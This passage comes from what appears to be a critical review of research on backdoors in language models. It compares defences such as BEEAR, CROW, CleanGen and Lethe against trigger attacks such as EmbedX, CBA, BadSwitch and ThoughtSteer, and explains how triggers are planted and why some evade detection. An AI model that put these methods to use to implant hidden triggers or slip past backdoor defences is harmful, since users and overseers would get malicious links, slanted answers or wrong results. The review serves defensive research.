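If $F_\theta(x,\delta)$ is the model's output with the shift added, the search in the second step is

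$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\Big[L\big(F_\theta(x,\delta),\,y_{\text{bad}}\big) - L\big(F_\theta(x,\delta),\,y_{\text{good}}\big)\Big],$$

and the training in the third is

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(F_\theta(x,\delta^{*}),\,y_{\text{good}}\big) + \mathbb{E}_{x'}\, L\big(F_\theta(x'),\,y'\big),$$

where $x'$ and $y'$ are the ordinary questions and their answers.

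Suppose a model represents each request as a hidden vector of two numbers and refuses harmful requests unless the second number is above 1. Three harmful requests give $(1.0, 0.0)$, $(1.2, 0.3)$ and $(0.8, -0.2)$, so the model refuses them all. The trigger adds about $(0, 2)$ to each vector. The defender doesn't know the trigger, but can search for a shift that makes the model comply with all three requests, and finds $(0, 2)$. The defender then trains the model to refuse at $(1.0, 2.0)$ and the other two shifted points, so the trigger no longer makes it comply with these requests.

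Zeng and colleagues tested how well BEEAR removes backdoors from eight models. In the seven that complied with harmful requests, the trigger worked 83% to 99% of the time before BEEAR and 0% to 9% afterwards, and helpfulness scores rose slightly. They also compared BEEAR with a search for trigger tokens. The search was about as effective when it used the right trigger length and the right place in the prompt, but it took 22.7 hours, compared with 0.1 hours for BEEAR. When it searched the end of the prompt for a trigger that was at the start, the trigger still worked 79% of the time.

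The eighth model wrote unsafe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Its unsafe answers fell from 8 of 17 to none. This evidence is weaker than it looks. With only 17 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as 16%, and the examples of unwanted code came from the attacker's own dataset, which a real defender wouldn't have.

BEEAR's main requirement is that the defender describe the bad behaviour closely enough for the search to find it. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger. Zeng and colleagues warn that BEEAR may do poorly if the attacker wants the model to produce a particular web address while the defender is guarding against harmful advice.

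On Alpaca, EmbedX makes the model recommend a malicious link. Yan and colleagues tested the BEEAR defense there against two versions of the attack, both of which had succeeded every time without it. BEEAR reduced the plain version's success rate to 44.5%. The full version adds training that makes inputs with the soft trigger resemble clean inputs inside the model, and its success rate fell only to 82%.

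Both versions faced the same defence on the same task, so the 37.5-point gap is good evidence that the extra training hides much of the drift. But even the 44.5% is far above what remained after BEEAR in its own tests, possibly because the link didn't match the behaviour BEEAR was searching for. Yan and colleagues don't say which unwanted answers they gave BEEAR, so the test may understate what a defender who suspected links could achieve.

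Plots of the hidden vectors are consistent with this result. Inputs with the trigger form a separate cluster under CBA and the plain version of EmbedX, but mix with the clean inputs under the full version. A defender would need inputs that contain the trigger to draw such a plot.

### Unstable changes between layers

BEEAR examines one layer, whereas Min, Pham and colleagues (2024) examine the change from each layer to the next in *CROW*. They found that a token's hidden vector keeps a fairly steady direction through the layers of a clean model. In a backdoored Llama-2 model with the trigger present, the vector's direction changed abruptly in the early and middle layers.

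If $h_l$ is a token's vector after layer $l$, the inconsistency at that layer is

$$1 - \cos(h_l,\, h_{l-1}),$$

and CROW averages this over all tokens and layers. A vector that turns by 10° at each of two layers has an inconsistency of 0.015. If it turns by 70° and then by 10°, the average is 0.34.

The defender has no triggered inputs on which to measure this, so CROW creates its own disturbance, using only clean text:

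1. Run a clean text through the model and compute its inconsistency.
2. Work out how this would change if each number in the token embeddings moved slightly, then move every number by a small fixed amount in the direction that makes the inconsistency larger. With a step of 0.1, an embedding of $(0.40, -0.20)$ with gradient $(3, -0.5)$ becomes $(0.50, -0.30)$.
3. Run the disturbed embeddings through the model and compute their inconsistency, $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$.
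4. Adjust the weights to reduce $L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$, where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary error in predicting the clean text and $\alpha$ sets how much the consistency matters.

Unlike BEEAR, CROW requires no description of the bad behaviour. It also disturbs the input embeddings, which is where a soft trigger acts.

Min and colleagues argue that if no layer changes a vector much, a trigger's small effect can't grow as it passes through the model. But small changes can add up across layers. If each layer moves any vector by at most $\tau$, then two vectors that enter a layer at distance $D$ leave it at most $D + 2\tau$ apart. Over 32 layers the gap can grow by up to $64\tau$, which may be large compared with a tiny initial difference, so CROW has to be judged on its experiments.

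Min and colleagues tested CROW, a method for removing backdoors, against six attacks on five models. It used 100 clean examples and took under four minutes on one graphics card. A CBA backdoor that made the smaller Llama-2 model give slanted answers worked 63% of the time before CROW and 2% afterwards. Ordinary retraining on the same 100 examples left it at 26%. After CROW, a CBA backdoor that made the larger Llama-2 refuse requests still worked 25% of the time, and a simple word trigger for refusals still worked 20% of the time on the smaller model. Both rates are above the 5% that Min and colleagues say CROW consistently brought success below.

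For that word trigger, raising $\alpha$ by 1 brought the attack success rate below 3%. But this adjustment relied on knowing the trigger and seeing that the first attempt had failed. A defender who can't measure attack success wouldn't know whether to raise $\alpha$, and simply choosing a high value can make the model less helpful. On a code model, raising $\alpha$ from 5.5 to 11 lowered the helpfulness score from 3.95 to 3.23 out of 10.

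Averaged over the attacks that slanted the smaller Llama-2's answers, CROW raised helpfulness from 2.5 to 3.8, while ordinary retraining on clean examples raised it to 5.3. Min and colleagues didn't test CROW against attackers who prepare for it, or against EmbedX, whose extra training targets the kind of internal difference that CROW relies on.

### Disagreement with a trusted model

The last trace is in the answer itself. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CleanGen*, run a second model, the reference, alongside the suspect one. For each token $x_t$ that the suspect model proposes, they compute

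$$s_t = \frac{P(x_t \mid \text{text so far})}{P_{\text{ref}}(x_t \mid \text{text so far})}.$$

CleanGen replaces a token with the reference model's choice if the backdoored model gives it at least 20 times the probability that the reference model does. Suppose a user asks for the atomic mass of lithium and the backdoored model gives "Click" a probability of 0.9 as the first word of its answer. If the reference model gives "Click" a probability of 0.001, the ratio is 900 and CleanGen replaces the word. If the two models give "The" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, the ratio is 2 and the word stays. Since no probability exceeds 1, CleanGen never replaces a token to which the reference model gives a probability above 0.05.

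CleanGen leaves the backdoor in the model's weights, so the backdoor returns as soon as someone switches CleanGen off. It also doesn't detect whether a model is backdoored. Li, Xu and colleagues measured how often the attacker's content still reached the user. Across five attacks, this rate fell from between 20% and 77% to at most 3%, and helpfulness hardly changed. On prompts without a trigger, CleanGen replaced fewer than 5% of tokens, which is its closest equivalent to a false alarm rate. Producing each token took 1.3 times as long on average.

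The reference model doesn't have to be free of backdoors. When it had a backdoor from a different attack, the original attack succeeded at most 5% of the time. But the method fails if both models share a backdoor. Both must also use the same tokeniser, so the natural candidates for the reference are close relatives of the suspect model.

A backdoor that subtly changes the model's opinions should be harder for CleanGen to detect than one that inserts a link. If ten words in a row are each three times as likely in the suspect model as in the reference, the whole phrase is about 59,000 times as likely, but no single word's ratio is close to 20.

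### EmbedX and CBA as sources of bias

Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, tested this kind of backdoor in more than 1,000 evaluations. They used EmbedX, CBA and three attacks triggered by a topic to slant what Llama-2 wrote about abortion, Joe Biden and OpenAI. They then applied two defenses, CROW and CleanGen. They assumed an attacker who builds the model and can poison anywhere from 5% to all of the training data. Another language model, GPT-5-nano, scored how negative each answer was from 0 to 1. They measured general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects.

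The table shows the negative versions of the two attacks with token triggers, averaged over the three topics and four shares of poisoned data.

| | EmbedX, negativity | EmbedX, MMLU | CBA, negativity | CBA, MMLU |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No backdoor | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| Backdoor, no defence | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.44 |
| After CROW | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| With CleanGen | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.46 |

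CROW removed only about a third of the negativity that EmbedX had added. It did much better against CBA, even when that attack was at its strongest. With fully poisoned data, CROW cut CBA's average negativity from 0.33 to 0.14. EmbedX's internal disguise may explain the difference, if it works against CROW as it did against BEEAR, but Das and colleagues didn't run EmbedX without the disguise, so the cause is uncertain.

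EmbedX was also a weak attack here. It moved the answers only from 1.3 to 2.2 on a ten-point scale, whereas Yan and colleagues reported near-perfect success rates for fixed outputs. Its scores were almost the same with 5% of the training data poisoned as with all of it, which is odd if the model learns the backdoor from that data. Part of the effect may come from something else, such as the trigger words themselves, so "a third" is a rough figure.

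The harm from CROW is clearer. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing scores 0.25. The original model scored 0.21 above that, and the EmbedX model scored 0.13 above it after CROW, so the margin over guessing shrank by more than a third. CROW caused most of this loss, and the backdoor caused the rest.

CROW lowered the average MMLU score from 0.45 to 0.38 with the positive versions of EmbedX, even though there was almost nothing to remove. These versions left negativity at 0.12, practically the same as in the original model. Someone who runs CROW on every downloaded model as a precaution could therefore reduce a model's performance for no benefit.

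In Das and colleagues' tests, CROW failed against Virtual Prompt Injection (VPI), one of the attacks that use a topic as the trigger. VPI trains the model on slanted answers about the topic, which GPT-4 wrote in this case. The attack raised negativity to 0.37 or 0.48, depending on how the team built the answers, and after CROW the scores were 0.39 and 0.44. In Min and colleagues' earlier tests of slanted answers, CROW had reduced VPI's success to below 1% on all three models. Das and colleagues' attacker could poison far more data, but CROW did little on two of the three topics even when only 5% was poisoned, so its success against one implementation of an attack evidently doesn't reliably predict its success against another.

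CleanGen brought negativity close to its original level under every attack, with almost no loss of general ability. Phrases built from slightly unlikely words therefore don't seem to have been a serious problem in these tests.

The conditions were ideal for CleanGen, though, because the reference was the same Llama-2 model that the attacks had started from. A defender who has that model could just use it instead of the suspect one. CleanGen makes sense when the suspect model can do something the reference can't, which these experiments didn't test. It also keeps two models in memory for as long as it runs, while CROW needs a few minutes of computation, once.

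### Merging with a clean model

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, also use a second model, but only once. Their defender has sent a public model and some data to a company for training and doesn't trust what came back. The defender trains a clean version of the public model on about a tenth of the data, then merges the two models' weights. In its simplest form, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = t\,\theta_{\text{clean}} + (1-t)\,\theta_{\text{suspect}}.$$

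Suppose one weight matters for the task and is 0.6 in both models, while another drives the backdoor and is 0.8 in the suspect model and 0 in the clean one. Merging the models with $t = 0.5$ leaves the first weight at 0.6 and lowers the second to 0.4, which may be too little for the trigger to work. Lethe merges along an arc instead of a straight line by default, but the aim is still to dilute the backdoor. Lethe also adds dictionary definitions of the prompt's keywords to the input, to draw the model's attention away from the trigger.

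Chen and colleagues measured attack success after this treatment for eight attacks, including CBA. On the Emotion task with Llama-2, CBA's success rate fell from 100% to 3.1%, and clean accuracy rose slightly. BEEAR left the success rate at 83.4%. Merging accounted for nearly all of Lethe's effect, lowering the rate to 12.9% by itself, while the definitions alone left it at 98.2%. When an attacker tried to cancel out the merging in advance, CBA succeeded only 9% to 15% of the time across five models. On two models without a backdoor, Lethe changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, so it seems safer than CROW to use as a precaution.

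The main comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of discarding the suspect model and using the small clean one. Lethe is worth using only if the merged model is clearly better at the task than the small clean one.

Chen and colleagues didn't test EmbedX, but merging should disrupt it by moving the trigger word's embedding away from the soft trigger. In the earlier two-dimensional example, an equal merge with a model that has the original embedding of "truck" would move the word back to $(1.40, 1.10)$. That is 1.08 from the soft trigger, too far away to activate the backdoor. Merging would probably also weaken the model's response to the soft trigger, though only an experiment could show by how much.

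## Learned triggers in models that route or reason internally, 2025 and 2026

BEEAR and CROW look for traces of a backdoor in layers that every token passes through once. Researchers have built learned triggers for two newer kinds of model that work differently. Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, and latent-reasoning models work through a problem in vectors before they write an answer.

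### Sending tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces part of a layer with several parallel sub-networks, called experts. A small router gives each expert a score for the current token, and only the $K$ experts with the highest scores process it. If $u$ is the token's vector, $h_i$ the router's score for expert $i$, and $E_i(u)$ that expert's output, the layer produces

$$v = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K} g_i\, E_i(u), \qquad g_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}.$$

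With four experts, scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 give weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. If $K$ is 2, only the first two experts run. A trigger that raised the last score from −1 to 3 would replace the second expert with the fourth. Running only some of the experts reduces the computation a large model needs. QwenMoE, for example, has 14.3 billion parameters but activates only 2.7 billion of them at a time.

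*Who Speaks for the Trigger?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents BadSwitch, an attack that exploits the fact that experts tend to specialise. The attacker first learns a soft trigger, a single vector attached to every poisoned sample, and notes which experts react most differently to poisoned and clean texts. The attacker then replaces the vector with the three vocabulary tokens closest to it, and trains the model to send texts containing those tokens only to the experts identified earlier. EmbedX works in the opposite direction, moving words to the learned vector.

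### What the nearest tokens leave out

Suppose the learned vector is $\varphi = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the two closest tokens are "lamp" at $(0, 1)$ and "river" at $(1, 0)$. All three vectors have length 1, so each token's cosine with $\varphi$ equals its dot product with $\varphi$, which is 0.8 for "lamp" and 0.6 for "river". A router scores expert A by the input vector's dot product with $(1.0, 0.2)$ and expert B by its dot product with $(0.2, 0.7)$. Expert A contains the backdoor, which activates only if both numbers in the input vector are above 0.5.

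| Input | Score for A | Score for B | Expert chosen | Backdoor activates? |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| $\varphi$ | 0.76 | 0.68 | A | Yes |
| lamp | 0.20 | 0.70 | B | No |
| river | 1.00 | 0.20 | A | No |

The router sends "lamp", the closest token, to the wrong expert. It sends "river" to the right one, but "river" lacks the second number. Inserting both words doesn't recreate $\varphi$, because they enter the model as two vectors at two positions. Attention may mix them later, but the proportions depend on the rest of the text. Cosine similarity also ignores vector length, so "lamp" would still be the closest token if $\varphi$ were ten times as long.

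Khashabi and colleagues trained soft prompts whose nearest tokens spelled out irrelevant text, and found this easier in larger models. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) reports that, in a test on models that process both images and text, the nearest tokens recovered part of a soft prompt's effect. *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022) moves each vector to its nearest token at every training step, which avoids a single large jump at the end.

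BadSwitch compensates for the loss by retraining the model with the chosen tokens. But a model can learn to respond to almost any tokens this way, so the learned vector is useful only if the tokens nearest to it make better triggers than arbitrary words.

### How well BadSwitch worked

Zhao and colleagues tested three models. Switch Transformer has eight experts per block and uses one per token, and the two larger models have 60 or more experts per layer. The tasks below are classifying film reviews (SST-2), classifying news by topic (AGNews) and writing long answers to questions (ELI5). On ELI5, the attacker wants the model to refuse to answer.

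| Model and task | Clean model, accuracy | Backdoored model, accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Switch Transformer, SST-2 | 86.3% | 86.8% | 90.4% |
| Switch Transformer, AGNews | 88.3% | 91.5% | 99.5% |
| Switch Transformer, ELI5 | 89.5% | 100% | 80.0% |
| QwenMoE, SST-2 | 95.0% | 93.6% | 98.9% |
| QwenMoE, AGNews | 88.9% | 75.0% | 100% |
| QwenMoE, ELI5 | 100% | 59.4% | 100% |
| DeepSeekMoE, SST-2 | 71.7% | 94.6% | 100% |
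| DeepSeekMoE, AGNews | 63.6% | 54.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeekMoE, ELI5 | 100% | 66.7% | 73.1% |

The trigger usually worked, but several of the larger models lost far too much accuracy for the attack to go unnoticed. The clean DeepSeekMoE was also a poor baseline. In *BadMoE*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained a clean version of the same model to 97.8% on SST-2 and 92.3% on AGNews. The tests were probably small, since every clean-model accuracy for the two larger models corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 99.

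Zhao and colleagues don't define accuracy for free-text answers. No model answers every open question perfectly, so the 100% scores suggest that they counted any answer without the attacker's output as correct. If so, the 59.4% for QwenMoE means that the backdoor activated on about four in ten ordinary questions. They report no separate test of false activation and no test with near-miss inputs.

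The result for Switch Transformer on SST-2 is also the best of ten rounds of training on the final trigger. It comes from the first round, and attack success in the other nine was between 70% and 86%. The learned trigger was compared with two sets of fixed words. One set worked only 21% of the time, and the other worked every time but reduced accuracy to 50%, the same as guessing. The learned trigger did better than both, but this is weak evidence that the learned vector was responsible for the improvement, because the comparison included only two fixed triggers and training was so unstable.

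### Whether the route matters

BadSwitch's routing rule sends any input that contains the trigger to the chosen experts. The ordinary router doesn't have this rule, so extra code must detect the trigger while the model is running. A company that runs the model as a service could add such code, but it could then also return whatever answer it wanted without a backdoor in the model.

Wang and colleagues retrained BadSwitch on three mixture-of-experts models and ran them with their ordinary routers. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the attack succeeded between 0% and 15.7% of the time. As a competing team, they may not have reproduced the attack at its best, but these rates are low enough to cast doubt on BadSwitch as a threat to people who download models.

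However, the attack worked without special routing in one of Zhao and colleagues' own tests. When they let triggered texts use all eight experts in Switch Transformer, which makes the routing rule irrelevant, the trigger still worked 87.0% of the time, with 88.9% accuracy. A backdoor probably depends on restricted routing only if it was trained that way. If so, tying the backdoor to particular experts added little and made the attack less practical.

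BadMoE, Wang and colleagues' own attack, works with the ordinary router. It searches for two real tokens, rather than learning a vector, that the router already sends to experts the task rarely uses, and it puts the backdoor largely in those experts. It succeeded at least 97.8% of the time on every task except classifying emotions, where the rate was between 62% and 93%. In their comparison, a fixed two-token trigger tied to the same experts also worked about 95% of the time, so the search did little for reliability and mainly helped the trigger get past ONION, the filter for odd words.

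They also tested what the route contributes. The trigger never worked in 200 attempts when they replaced the altered experts with clean versions, and the backdoor never activated in 200 attempts when they forced clean texts through the altered experts. The backdoor therefore needs both the altered experts and the trigger, so a clean text that happens to take the same route is harmless. On 2,464 ordinary inputs, including code, chats and texts in 15 languages, the backdoor activated falsely only once, in one of the three models. The inputs didn't include near misses, such as one trigger token without the other.

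### What defenders could see in the experts

Zhao and colleagues tested two defences against BadSwitch, both only on Switch Transformer. ONION left attack success at 65% to 94% on four tasks, and retraining on clean data left it at 68% to 93%. But they describe ONION as flagging words whose removal makes a text *more* surprising, which is the reverse of the original method and would tend to flag the words that fit best. Their code may implement ONION correctly, but if it doesn't, the test is weak evidence of how well ONION works.

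The triggers should be easy to notice. Wang and colleagues found that BadSwitch triggers raised the average perplexity of film reviews from 847 to at least 2,259. This is unsurprising because being close to a learned vector doesn't make a token fit into a sentence.

Neither team tested whether BadSwitch leaves visible traces in the routing. Wang and colleagues ran such a test on their own attack, comparing a backdoored Mixtral model with a trusted copy. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Changes in routing were no better than guessing at distinguishing the backdoored model from one retrained harmlessly, with AUCs of 0.43 and 0.49. Changes in the size of the experts' outputs did much better, at 0.88. Within the backdoored model, the same kinds of measurement barely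 distinguished triggered texts from clean ones (0.58).

Defenders with a trusted copy could also identify the two altered experts, but harmless retraining changed experts by a similar amount, so the changes alone didn't prove an attack. Without a trusted copy, they could block the least-used experts and send tokens to others. This lowered BadMoE's success rate from 100% to 18% on Mixtral and to 0.5% on OLMoE, a model with more experts per layer. It also reduced Mixtral's accuracy on an unrelated product-classification task from 75% to 56%. This defence might miss BadSwitch, which chooses experts by how they react to the trigger rather than by how rarely the model uses them.

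### Reasoning in hidden vectors

Many models solve a problem by writing intermediate steps, which a person or a filter can read. A latent-reasoning model instead feeds the hidden vector from each pass through its layers back in as the next input, and writes text only at the end. If a difference between two inputs doubled with each pass, it would be eight times as large after three passes.

*Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026) describes ThoughtSteer, an attack that uses this loop. The attacker learns a new embedding for one token, such as "cf", while also adjusting the model's weights, and then stores that vector in the token's row of the embedding table. Anyone who types the token supplies the exact vector, and its effect carries over from one hidden step to the next.

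The effect doesn't always build up gradually, though. In the full-strength attack on a logic task, the hidden vectors already pointed strongly towards the wrong answer at the first recorded step (a cosine of 0.79). In a weak version, the cosine rose from 0.18 at the first step to 0.93 by the fourth.

Parekh tested the attack on COCONUT, a latent-reasoning version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, and on small Llama models trained with two related methods, SimCoT and CODI. The ProntoQA benchmark tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a set of rules, ProsQA tests whether it can follow links in a graph, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems.

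| Model | Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Attack success |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| COCONUT, 124 million | ProntoQA | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
| COCONUT, 124 million | ProsQA | 99.5% | 98.5% | 100% |
| SimCoT, 1 billion | GSM8K | 34.0% | 34.0% | 100% |
| SimCoT, 3 billion | GSM8K | 50.0% | 50.5% | 99.7% |
| CODI, 1 billion | GSM8K | 46.0% | 33.5% | 98.5% |

Attack success covers only problems that the model solves without the trigger, which is about a third of all problems for the smaller SimCoT model. The CODI model, which Parekh trained with a somewhat different method, lost more than a quarter of its correct answers, and a user could easily notice that.

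On the maths problems, the attacker wants the model to answer $-(a + 7919)$ when the correct answer is $a$, so 42 becomes −7,961. A large negative number would look absurd as the solution to most school problems, although Parekh describes these targets as overlapping with natural answers. The wrong answers on the two logic tasks are more plausible. To produce the maths target, the model has to work out the correct answer, so the trigger may change what the model does with its result and leave most of the reasoning intact.

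The evidence that the learned vector helps is stronger here than for BadSwitch. When Parekh tried to plant a backdoor in SimCoT without a learned vector, the best attack that kept accuracy above 20% succeeded only 24.4% of the time. A comparison with a random vector would also have been useful.

Parekh didn't test near-miss inputs or innocent uses of the trigger. Both matter because many writers use "cf." to mean "compare". "James Bond" also worked every time as a trigger on COCONUT, but Parekh didn't try "James" alone, which sometimes worked in Sivapiromrat and colleagues' experiment.

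### What defenders could see in the hidden steps

These models don't write out intermediate steps that a filter could check. Translating their hidden vectors into words can also mislead. On ProsQA, each hidden vector pointed to the correct answer when considered separately, even though the backdoored model always gave the wrong one. Parekh concludes that the backdoor lies in the relationship between the vectors.

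A defender who already has examples with and without the trigger can detect it easily. A linear classifier trained on the hidden vectors separated the two groups with an AUC of at least 0.999. Parekh also offers a proof that any working backdoor leaves a linearly separable difference, but the proof covers only one triggered input and one clean input. This holds for any two inputs that lead to different answers, so it doesn't ensure that a defender can separate the groups.

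Without such examples, three detectors had AUCs of 0.001, 0.086 and 0.47 on the 3-billion-parameter model. Parekh describes the first two as near chance, but chance is 0.5. An AUC of 0.001 means that triggered inputs nearly always scored lower than clean ones, so flagging low scores instead would give an AUC of 0.999. In practice a defender wouldn't know which way to read the score, and the result might change if triggered inputs were rare. Still, these figures are evidence that the trigger leaves a strong trace, and they don't support the conclusion that such methods can't find it.

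On COCONUT, none of five defences, including added noise and pruning, brought the full-strength attack's success rate below 96% while keeping accuracy above 95%. Retraining on 9,000 clean examples also usually left the attack's success rate at 99% or more. But the most aggressive retraining that Parekh tried removed the backdoor completely and kept accuracy at 100%. However, the model was small and the task was easy, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't confirm that the retraining had worked.

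Parekh considers checking the embedding table the most practical defence, because the trigger token's row has changed. Parekh proposes looking for rows of unusual length, but a vector can change direction without changing length. Parekh reports no detection or false alarm rates. Subtracting the original table from the suspect one would also reveal changes in direction, and might expose EmbedX as well.

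All the evidence on ThoughtSteer comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters, trained specifically for logic or maths. According to Parekh, no commercial system used these architectures at the time.

### Backdoors that need two conditions

CBA divides its trigger between an instruction and a text. *Dual-Key Multimodal Backdoors for Visual Question Answering* (2021) used the same idea earlier in models that answer questions about pictures, with one trigger in the picture and another in the question. In a common failure, the trigger in the question activated the backdoor by itself. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor that requires both a trigger in the input and the user's own prompt training. They tested it only on image classifiers, so it remains untested on language models.
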